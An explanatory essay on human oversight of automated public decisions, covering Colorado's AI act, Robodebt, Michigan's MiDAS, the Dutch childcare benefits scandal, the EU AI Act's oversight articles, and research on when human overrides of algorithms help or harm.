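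Colorado's attorney general has limited this excuse in rules his department adopted on 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the relevant factors include the potential harm to the person, the cost and technical feasibility of review, and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence.

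An applicant who disagrees cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must usually first give a company 60 days to correct a violation he thinks can be corrected. For now, a federal court order prevents him from enforcing the act while xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, challenges it. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, and that the attorney general must wait until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The order also protects companies from enforcement over violations that occur before then. Companies must still comply from 1 January 2027, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) points out, so for a time people may have a right to review that no one can enforce.

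The woman in the benefit case might not have the right. The act covers public benefits but excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention. A court could read the exclusion narrowly, so that it covers flagging her file but not stopping her payments. She would also have to show that a benefit agency is a "person doing business in Colorado".

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme pursued people for supposed overpayments of benefits between 2015 and 2019. People could ask for a review, but winning one did not stop the agency from making the same mistake about other people.

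Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The scheme's software compared the income people had declared with their annual income in tax records. If someone did not satisfactorily explain a difference, the software could divide the annual figure by 26 and use the result as their income for every fortnight. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost his job, and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. The software would treat his income as A$1,000 in every fortnight, and the scheme would demand repayment of benefits he was entitled to.

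An average does not prove what anyone earned in a particular fortnight, so the debts had no legal basis. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

The government expected people to disprove their debts, often with payslips several years old. The first letters did not include the helpline's number. Those who persisted could appeal to a tribunal, and in 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, began ruling that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings, but kept averaging. Since the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other people with similar debts had little chance of hearing about the rulings.

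Going to court did not at first produce a general ruling either. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, but the government recalculated it as zero, which ended the dispute before a judge could rule on averaging. The government did not concede that a debt based on averaging was invalid until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato.

Katherine Prygodicz, who had twice been pursued for a debt of more than A$14,000, led a class action that followed, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The court approved the first settlement in June 2021. Under it, the government paid A$112 million, gave up invalid debts and accepted that some of its decisions were not valid, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The Australian broadcaster SBS reports that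 a royal commission then uncovered evidence that had not been considered in the settlement.

The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, and the Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the additional compensation as A$475 million, with up to A$73.5 million more for legal and administrative costs. People could choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The lawyers expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments based on individual assessments should begin in mid-2028.

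The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned people that they would not get this compensation unless they registered, and about 125,000 did, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). This is less than a third of the 433,000 people in the 2021 judgment, although some of those who did not register may have been ineligible. Compensation averages A$3,800 per registered claimant. The New Daily reports that the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total and that some of its victims went without food or took their own lives.

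### MiDAS

In Michigan, many people lost their chance to appeal before they knew they had reason to. MiDAS, the unemployment system that wrongly accused about 34,000 people of fraud, checked claims against employers' records for discrepancies. It sometimes spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with annual income. It then sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking once they found a job.

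If a claimant did not reply within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud and add a penalty of up to four times the disputed sum. She then had 30 days to appeal. Many learned of the finding only after the 30 days had passed, when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that the state later acknowledged that no person had checked the computer's conclusions.

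Michigan stopped making these findings automatically in 2015. A federal settlement made the change binding two years later, according to WKAR's *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017). Grant Bauserman and others sued the state for compensation in 2015, and the state agreed to pay after seven years of litigation, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). The Michigan Supreme Court first had to decide whether they had sued in time and whether they could claim damages for a due process violation.

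A judge gave final approval to the $20 million settlement in January 2024. According to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the class action included about 3,000 people, so they receive an average of under $7,000 each after legal fees. They are fewer than one in ten of the people MiDAS falsely accused, partly because the case concerned people whose money the state had wrongly collected.

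### Payments during the review

Both governments took money from people who had not had a fair chance to answer. Michigan was later sued again, over benefits paid during the pandemic. The agency had ordered people to repay benefits before deciding matters such as whether they had appealed in time, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). In May 2025, a court approved a $55 million settlement that also allowed the agency to resume collecting overpayments, according to Legal Reader's *Michigan Settles Pandemic-Era Unemployment Lawsuit* (2025).

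A rule that suspended decisions during a review would have prevented much of this harm. Article 22, the British safeguards and Colorado's act contain no such rule. Article 18 of the GDPR comes closest. If the woman disputes the accuracy of the wage record, she can ask the agency to restrict its use of that record while the agency checks it. But the article has exceptions, including one for important public interests, and does not expressly require the agency to resume her payments.

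American courts have considered whether due process requires a hearing before benefits stop. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing first, because an eligible recipient may have nothing to live on while she waits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. The Court weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards against the cost to the government. It thought disability claimants were less likely to be destitute and that medical reports made errors less likely. The woman in the benefit case resembles the claimants in *Goldberg*, and a fraud score is less reliable than a doctor's report.

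Continuing to pay everyone who asks for a review costs money. Suppose 100 people ask, a review takes eight weeks, and the benefit is €200 a week. If 30 of them are innocent, the other 70 receive €112,000 they are not entitled to. If the agency recovers half of it, the loss is €56,000, or about €1,870 for each innocent household that avoids eight weeks without income. More cheats may also ask for a review if payments continue while they wait. But finishing reviews in four weeks would halve the cost, so a duty to keep paying would give the agency a reason to hurry, whereas an agency that has already stopped the payments saves money by being slow.

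Paying €1,870 to prevent an eviction seems reasonable, though it would be harder to justify for someone with savings. An agency could limit the cost by paying only those who depend on the benefit, or by paying only until a person has made a first check of the evidence. In the woman's case, that check might be one phone call to the employer.

The case for suspending a decision during review is stronger when an agency is collecting an old debt, as in Robodebt and MiDAS. The agency pays out nothing more while it waits, and it can usually still collect the debt after the review if the debt proves genuine.

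## What an overseer needs in order to override

In the benefit case, an overseer could have cleared the woman with one phone call to her employer before her payments stopped. The overseer would have needed access to the wage records, a few spare minutes and a manager who accepted the time this took. The EU's AI Act secures some of these conditions for overseers of high-risk systems. Article 14 sets duties for the provider, the company that builds the system, and Article 26 sets duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

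The postponement reported by the National Law Review covers both articles, so neither applies to the Act's listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027. A deployer may not avoid these duties by having an employee sign each decision. The National Law Review notes that a system used in employment may count as high-risk even where a human formally decides.

### The abilities in Article 14

The current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that lets overseers do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

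An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to notice when it malfunctions. In the benefit case, he should know that the software matches wages to people by insurance number and cannot tell a hidden job from a mistyped digit. He must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The Act requires only awareness of this bias, and a caseworker could be aware of it and still go on confirming flags.

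A system's output can be hard to interpret correctly. A fraud score of 0.8 may be a calibrated probability of cheating, or only mean that the claimant scores higher than 80 per cent of the others. If 2 per cent of claimants cheat, then even if every cheat is in the top fifth of scores, nine out of ten claimants in that fifth are honest. A caseworker who mistakes a ranking for a probability will therefore suspect many honest people.

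The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act does not specify when the overseer should do so. Finally, the overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For a factory robot, that usually means standing still. If a benefit system stopped the day before payments were due, nobody would receive any money, so its safe state should probably be to continue paying last month's amounts.

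Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database of photographs. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each misses one false match in ten, and they err independently, both will miss only one in a hundred. If one of them trusts the other's judgment instead of checking, the figure stays at one in ten. *Recital 73* in the Act's preamble, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system and suggests that automatic log entries may be enough to record the checks. Such entries can show that two people confirmed a match, but not whether both compared the faces. The double check is also not required in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, although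 a false match in those fields can lead to someone being detained.

### What the deployer must add

A provider can build an override button into a system, but only the agency deploying it can authorise a caseworker to use it. *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think that it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps to make them. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so a claimant who asks after a year whether anybody opened her file may find that the agency has deleted the record.

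Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An agency could train its caseworkers well and give them full authority, but still assign each of them 400 files a day. A claimant might argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the article does not mention time. Unlike the Platform Work Directive, it also does not forbid employers to punish staff for overriding too often.

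### Gates and switches

Article 22 of the GDPR encourages organisations to make a person part of each decision. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires that someone be able to watch the system and step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person to a gate when every decision needs her contribution, and to a switch when she can redirect a process that would run without her.

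Whether an overseer is a gate or a switch depends on what happens if he does nothing. If the woman's payments continue until a caseworker confirms the flag, he is a gate. If they stop at midnight unless he objects, he is a switch. On an older scale of automation, which Baum and Laux discuss, a computer that acts once a human approves is at level 5, and one that gives the human a limited time to veto is at level 6. The levels are adjacent, but if the caseworker is off sick, the woman keeps her money at level 5 and loses it at level 6.

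A gate, where a person must approve each decision, is the stronger safeguard if that person pays attention. Baum and Laux argue that someone who approves everything without judgement offers no meaningful oversight, and that a well-prepared overseer with a switch to stop the system may protect people better. If a payroll company mixes up two columns in a file and credits 80 claimants with somebody else's wages, a caseworker who confirms flags one at a time may see three of these cases and find each plausible. A colleague who approves no individual decisions but watches the totals will see that flags from one payroll company have jumped from two a week to 80. She can suspend every decision that relies on the file and ring the company.

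Baum and Laux argue from definitions and examples, not from measurements of how much harm each arrangement prevents. The contrast between the two laws is also smaller than their wording suggests, because courts already require a reviewer to do more than be present. Switches have weaknesses too. Someone who watches a system that mostly works has to stay alert without the practice that comes from deciding cases. In the benefit case, such an overseer would probably have missed the woman's wrong insurance number, because that single mistake left the totals almost unchanged, and could not have given her reasons for the decision without having examined it.

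Often the same caseworker has to both run a process and oversee it, and people find it hard to be critical of a process they are running. Where an agency cannot avoid this, Baum and Laux recommend layers of oversight, so that someone independent of the caseworker reviews patterns across many files or checks whether the whole procedure is lawful.

### Five conditions

Whether overseers must approve each decision or can only step in to stop one, they can realistically override it only if they have authority, competence, information, time and freedom from penalty. Lacking any one of these can make the others useless.

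An overseer needs the authority to change the result for the claimant, not merely pass on a doubt to somebody who may ignore it. The overseer also needs competence, which includes knowing the system's weak points as well as benefits law. This competence can fade. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has worked with a warning system for intensive care patients for so long that she now sees danger as the system represents it. She can still override the system, but she is no longer a fully independent check on it.

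An overseer needs evidence other than the score and some idea of how the score was produced. The employer may not know how it was produced. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined recruitment systems built on another company's language model. If that company discloses too little about its model, the firm that builds the recruitment system may be unable to document it properly, and the employer who buys it may struggle to oversee it.

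Time is the easiest condition to calculate. A caseworker with 400 cases in a 7.5-hour day has 67.5 seconds for each if he takes no breaks. If he spends ten minutes on each of the 20 files that worry him most, he has about 39 seconds for each of the other 380, and in that time he has to decide whether the file needs a longer check. If a proper check takes six minutes, he can do 75 a day, and the agency would need more than five caseworkers to check all 400.

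A penalty can be as informal as a request for an explanation. Some managers ask for one when a caseworker has cleared someone who turns out to have cheated, but never when he has confirmed a flag against someone who turns out to be honest. A caseworker who is unsure will then confirm the flag, because only an override can get him into trouble. The agency could remove this incentive by reviewing a sample of both overrides and confirmations. Unless all five conditions are met, the caseworker also risks becoming what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system he could not control.

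### Where to put the person

An agency can meet these conditions with less staff time if it chooses carefully what people review and when. In the following example, a system decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 300 wrong, and a proper check of one claim takes 12 minutes.

| Design | What the person sees, and when | Staff time per month | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on each output | The output and the file, before the decision takes effect | 2,000 hours | Approval becomes a habit |
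| Deciding before seeing the output | The file alone, and then the output | 2,000 hours, plus time to settle disagreements | The person gives a hasty first answer and drops it once the output appears |
| Review of flagged cases only | 500 files that the system has picked out | 100 hours | Nobody sees the mistakes in the other 9,500 |
| Random audit | 200 files drawn by lot, usually afterwards | 40 hours | The agency finds a fault but not most of its victims |
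| Stop control | Totals, complaints and warnings while the system runs | Little until someone uses it, then up to 2,000 hours | Nobody knows when to use it, or nobody dares |

At 67.5 seconds a file, the agency could collect all 10,000 signatures in under 190 hours. Sign-off is therefore likely to be either very expensive or a formality. Caseworkers' judgement stays most independent when they write down their own conclusion before they see the system's, and any disagreement shows them where to look again. But this saves no labour, so it suits serious decisions or a sample of ordinary ones.

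Reviewing only the 500 flagged files takes a twentieth of the work of checking everything. If those files contain 200 of the 300 mistakes, careful reviewers can correct those 200, but the other 100 remain in files that nobody opens. A random audit can reach those files too. A random sample of 200 files should contain about six mistakes, from which the agency could estimate that its error rate is between 1 and 6 per cent. That would be enough to notice that a system had started to go badly wrong, but it would leave 294 people with a wrong decision. If the agency audits before the decisions take effect, it at least protects the people whose files it draws.

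A stop control depends on the other designs, because whoever holds it needs a reason to use it, usually from an audit or complaints. Stopping the system also means the agency must decide 10,000 claims by hand or leave people waiting.

For a benefit agency, a combination of three safeguards looks best. Caseworkers would examine every flagged file before any payment stopped, an audit would cover the other files, and someone outside the team would be able to stop the system. The checks would take 140 hours a month instead of 2,000. The combination would still fail if the system flagged the wrong people.

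### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly demanded repayments from tens of thousands of parents, often over small mistakes, and the government resigned in January 2021. One of the benefits office's many ways of selecting people for checks was a risk classification model for childcare and housing benefit, which it used from April 2013 to November 2019. Each month, the model gave every application awaiting a decision a score from 0 to 1, and staff checked those with the highest scores. How many they checked depended on how many staff were available.

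Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) criticised the office for not telling reviewers why the files sent to them had high scores. The junior finance minister confirmed this a month later in a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). According to the letter, reviewers did not know the score either. They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked the applicant for documents if something seemed wrong.

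Hiding the score had some merit, since a reviewer cannot defer to a number he never sees. The score might also have misled him. The average was 0.05 and more than 90 per cent of scores were below 0.2, so a 0.3 could look harmless when it was higher than nearly all the others. But reviewers presumably knew that most files had reached them because something looked suspicious, and without the reasons they could neither challenge the suspicion nor explain it to the applicant. Until October 2018, the model for childcare benefit treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the data protection authority later found discriminatory. A reviewer who had been shown that nationality was a factor could have objected.

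On paper, the staff were free to depart from the model. An official study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), states that staff, and never the model, decided who was entitled to a benefit. Staff lowered or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the nearly 93,000 applications that the model selected. They evidently left the benefit alone or raised it in the rest, so they do not appear to have been rubber-stamping the model's selections.

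The reviewers still had to follow the law, which the office applied so strictly that a small mistake could greatly reduce what a family was entitled to. They also could not undo the wait, because new applicants received nothing until the check was over, sometimes for several months. The model's selection could therefore put a family in financial trouble before anyone had opened the file.

Staff could also wrongly cut an applicant's benefit if she did not send a document or the office failed to record it properly. The study examined 600 childcare applications that the model had selected. Staff had written to 448 of the applicants for information, and 221 of those did not reply or replied only in part. Only 71 of the 221 got a reminder before staff made a decision.

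The study found no sign that reviewers were harsher on people selected by the model than on people they checked for other reasons. In a comparison group for childcare benefit, reminders were even rarer, at 14 for 197 missing or incomplete replies. Benefits office employees went through the files, and two outside professors validated the method and results. But the office also considered the applicants in the comparison group high-risk, and the researchers deliberately did not examine whether the model had picked the right people or whether the individual decisions were correct.

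The discrimination lay in the selection. According to figures published by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, the odds that the model would select a childcare benefit recipient in 2018 were 5.74 times as high for recipients of foreign descent as for those of Dutch descent. Fair reviewers could not have corrected this, because if two groups make mistakes equally often but staff check one of them five times as often, they will find five times as many mistakes in that group relative to its size.

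The office also used the reviewed files to train the model to recognise wrong applications. If staff had cut a benefit because of a lost document, that decision could count against similar applicants. Amnesty International calls the result a discriminatory loop. The Ministerie van Financiën gives a more mixed account. It says that nationality came to carry less weight over the years, as the model received more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, and that the office also supplied some randomly chosen files. The reviewers' decisions still helped determine whom the model would select next, and the reviewers could not see how.

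### A human face for a machine's decision

An agency with a system like the Dutch one can truthfully say that a person makes every decision. Critics of nominal review think such statements do harm because they make people accept systems they would otherwise reject. Ben Green, whom Wilson and colleagues quote, argues that oversight policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

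Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, explain how the mere appearance of a human decision can do harm. They use the term "skeuomorphic humanity" for cases where a person seems to be involved but a machine has full control. A skeuomorph is an object that imitates an older design, such as an electric candle. The false appearance deprives people of a proper chance to contest decisions, because they try to answer an official's reasoning that does not exist. It also hinders public debate, because citizens who think officials decide about benefits have no occasion to ask whether they want machines to do so. Organisations have a motive to keep up the appearance because fully automated processes put some users off.

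Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give appearances some weight. American judges must withdraw from cases in which they merely seem partial, because people's faith in the courts matters even if the judge would have been fair. But the rule does not let a partial judge keep a case by looking fair.

The Dutch reviewers did examine applications and let many of them through, so the charge does not fit them neatly. A more accurate complaint is that their work came too late in the process to justify the rest of it. According to the 2024 study, a parliamentary inquiry found that the model lacked statistically relevant risk indicators, that nobody had corrected it for bias and that it violated the right to equal treatment. Even a conscientious reviewer could not have noticed any of this from a single file.

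An agency can show whether its reviewers are able to override decisions by publishing how many files each reviewer handles in a day, what appears on the reviewer's screen, and who may change or stop the selection. If it says only that a human makes the final decision, claimants cannot tell whether their caseworker had 20 files that day or 400.

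## How people use the power to override

A caseworker with 20 files a day instead of 400 can still make an agency's decisions worse, because whenever he overrides the system he may be replacing a correct decision with a wrong one. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that people overturn, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that they overturn. If a decision has only two possible results, such as paying or not paying, override lowers the total number of errors only if

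e·d > (1 − e)·f.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them (5 per cent) wrong. Caseworkers overturn 40 per cent of the wrong decisions and 3 per cent of the 9,500 right ones. They fix 200 errors but create 285 new ones, because there are far more right decisions than wrong ones. The agency ends up with 585 errors instead of 500, even though its caseworkers are about 13 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one.

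To break even, reviewers would have to be 19 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one, because the system makes 19 correct decisions for every wrong one. They would have to be 4 times as likely if the system were wrong 20 per cent of the time, and 99 times as likely if it were wrong 1 per cent of the time. Overriding reduces the total number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right, and in the example only 200 of 485 are.

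If a wrongful refusal counts for more than a wrongful grant, whether overrides do more good than harm depends on their direction as well as how often they happen. If the caseworkers override only in claimants' favour, they correct 200 wrongful refusals and cause 285 wrongful grants. That is an improvement for anyone who thinks a wrongful refusal is more than 1.425 times as bad as a wrongful grant. If they override only against claimants, they correct 200 wrongful grants and cause 285 wrongful refusals, and counting each wrongful refusal double makes the result far worse.

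### What lawmakers assume

Most rules on human oversight rest on the assumption that staff can tell an algorithm's good outputs from its bad ones. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven require meaningful human involvement. None requires an agency to test beforehand whether its staff have this ability.

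Green compared these documents with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that the vast majority of it suggests people cannot reliably do what the rules require. They follow some of an algorithm's wrong advice, reject some of its right advice, and usually choose badly when they depart from it. In London, for example, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

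Much of this research is done in the laboratory. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, criticizes work on oversight for relying mostly on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or on conceptual argument. Field studies are rarer because they are difficult. An agency can easily count its overrides, but it can't tell which were right without knowing the truth about each case.

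### Polish job centres and Kentucky courts

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer score based on an interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. Staff could change a profile they thought was wrong, but in the scheme's early years they did so in only about six cases in a thousand. They had little time, and some feared having to justify a change to their supervisors. If 5 per cent of profiles were wrong, staff corrected at most 60 of the 500 mistakes in every 10,000 cases. Staff would also have changed few profiles if nearly all were correct, so the low rate alone does not prove neglect. Poland dropped the scheme in 2019, after its constitutional court ruled against the scheme's legal basis.

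Judges in Kentucky often departed from their algorithm's advice. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the points system that the state used in 2011 to estimate whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial. The system scored the answers to 12 questions, and judges saw only whether the defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk. That spring, 90 per cent of cases were rated low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32 per cent of those defendants without requiring money bail. In June, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from any low- or moderate-risk defendant.

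Judges could ignore the recommendation, and the median judge did so about two-thirds of the time, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by four percentage points, from 63 to 67 per cent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

The recommendation to waive money bail still made judges 30 to 40 per cent more likely to do so in borderline cases, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). The paper compared defendants just below the high-risk threshold, who received the recommendation, with those just above it, who did not, before and after the law changed. The method of calculating risk had stayed the same, so Albright thinks the recommendation mainly protected judges by shifting some of the blame to the legislature if a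 released defendant committed a crime.

An earlier version of the paper (Albright 2024) found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. The 2025 version omits this result from its abstract and introduction, so it deserves more caution than the main finding. But it agrees with other American studies in Green's review, in which judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

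### Sixty-two bail judges

The Kentucky figures do not show whether judges were right to depart from the advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines that question using 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention in about 16 per cent of cases and release in the rest. Judges overrode it in 18 per cent of all cases, rejecting about 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain. Because it recommended release far more often, harsh and lenient overrides were about equally common.

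A judge may override the algorithm simply because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, which need not be a mistake. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how many people would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated their risk from the records of similar people whom lenient judges had released. They could do this because defendants came before strict or lenient judges more or less by chance.

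On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and rearrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent would have done at least as well by tossing a coin to decide when to override. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues reported the same proportions in the study's 2025 journal version.

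The better judges had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put far more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, which the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone awaiting trial had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

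These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video link and lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions. The study therefore tests how well judges second-guess an algorithm using a written report, which is different from gathering new information, as a caseworker does when he phones a claimant's employer.

Bail is also unusual because the law in that city let judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so the researchers could count mistakes. Mistakes are harder to count in sentencing, which has several aims. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac in which age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. A judge who spares a 19-year-old prison because of his youth may agree entirely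 with the algorithm about his risk. A judge who is harsher on a defendant because he is Black can't justify the decision that way, but a simple count of overrides doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Screeners who noticed faulty scores

The strongest evidence in favour of overseers comes from a fault in a child welfare screening tool. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 by the risk to the children. The staff decided whether to send someone to investigate, but they needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk cases uninvestigated. The county later discovered that the tool had misread some records as zeros and had therefore displayed some wrong scores.

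*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. The data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after staff began using the tool. Staff did not follow the displayed score blindly. Among calls that displayed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The visits supported their judgement, with social workers opening a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

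Staff were less successful with inflated scores. They declined to investigate 34 per cent of all calls that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation, and 43 per cent of those it had marked by mistake. They therefore declined more often when the tool was wrong, but the difference was far smaller than 19 to one. The comparison is not quite fair to the staff, because they might reasonably drop even a correctly scored high-risk call, for example if a colleague had just investigated the family.

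De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the staff did so well, but they suggest several reasons. The staff had time to look at the original records, where the information that the tool had misread was still correct, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. The study supports the view that people can catch errors when they have independent evidence, but it does not establish that workers hired later will, since they might not have the same skill.

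Officials in Maryland miscalculated some of the sentences that the state's guidelines recommended to judges. De-Arteaga and colleagues recount that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high but to follow those for violent offences that were mistakenly too low.

### People and AI together

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues statistically pooled the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Wilson and colleagues report that the losses occurred in tasks that involved making decisions, while combinations did better at creating things such as text. Combining the two improved results when people outperformed the AI, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own.

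This is expected, because a more accurate system leaves people fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to spoil. The loss is measured against the AI working alone, so a better model could increase the loss and still improve the decisions people make with its help. Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to worse outcomes therefore does not follow. An agency that now relies entirely on caseworkers may gain from giving them a system's advice, even if the system alone would make still fewer mistakes.

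In an experiment published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some had an AI that discriminated, and others had one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those with the fair AI made less biased choices, though their own prejudices still influenced them. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. An overseer who shares the system's bias, or is not told to look for it, gives a rejected applicant little protection.

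Recent work with language models suggests the same, though there is less of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent, a language-model system that writes and tests software. They were confident but missed defects that caused no obvious failure, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault. A caseworker who checks only that every box on a form is filled in makes a similar mistake. Still, the study was small and concerned software, so it is weak evidence about benefit decisions.

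### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead an overseer to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm (an *omission error*) or to act on a false alarm despite evidence against it (a *commission error*). In the benefit case, a caseworker who stops the woman's money without noticing that her supposed employer is 400 kilometres away makes a commission error.

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is still more accurate than the available person. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper on college admissions, also describes *algorithm appreciation*, in which lay people give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. It cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least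 accurate recommendations.

According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers have found automation bias mostly in tasks such as flying a plane or diagnosing a disease, where somebody could in principle check the answer, and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasts of what people will do, where even a good algorithm is often visibly wrong. Time pressure and complexity make people rely on a system more. They rely on it less after seeing it repeat a mistake, but are more willing to use it if they can adjust its output a little. By this account, people should trust automated systems too much in fraud detection and too little in bail decisions.

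Incentives may also explain how people use overrides. McKay points out that people can see a judge's mistake when she releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but they cannot tell whether a defendant she kept in jail would have behaved well. It is therefore safer for her to demand bail against the algorithm's advice. For a caseworker whose manager questions only overrides, it is safer to confirm a fraud flag. The judge appears to distrust her algorithm and the caseworker appears to trust his too much, but both may be trying to avoid blame.

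### Remedies

Green found little evidence that explaining each output helps overseers notice errors, though lawmakers often hope it will. In several experiments, explanations did not help people use an algorithm's predictions, and some made people trust wrong predictions more. In one experiment, explanations unrelated to how the algorithm worked had this effect. In another, people who could see a model's inner workings were worse at detecting its mistakes.

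The hotline staff saw only a number, with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged staff from checking the original records. An overseer probably gains more from the evidence than from a system's summary of it. The Dutch benefits reviewers are a partial exception, because they had no way to see that the model counted nationality.

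Training helps somewhat, but automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion has worked better. Green cites experiments from 2019 and 2021 in which this improved the joint result, and he considers it one of the more promising remedies.

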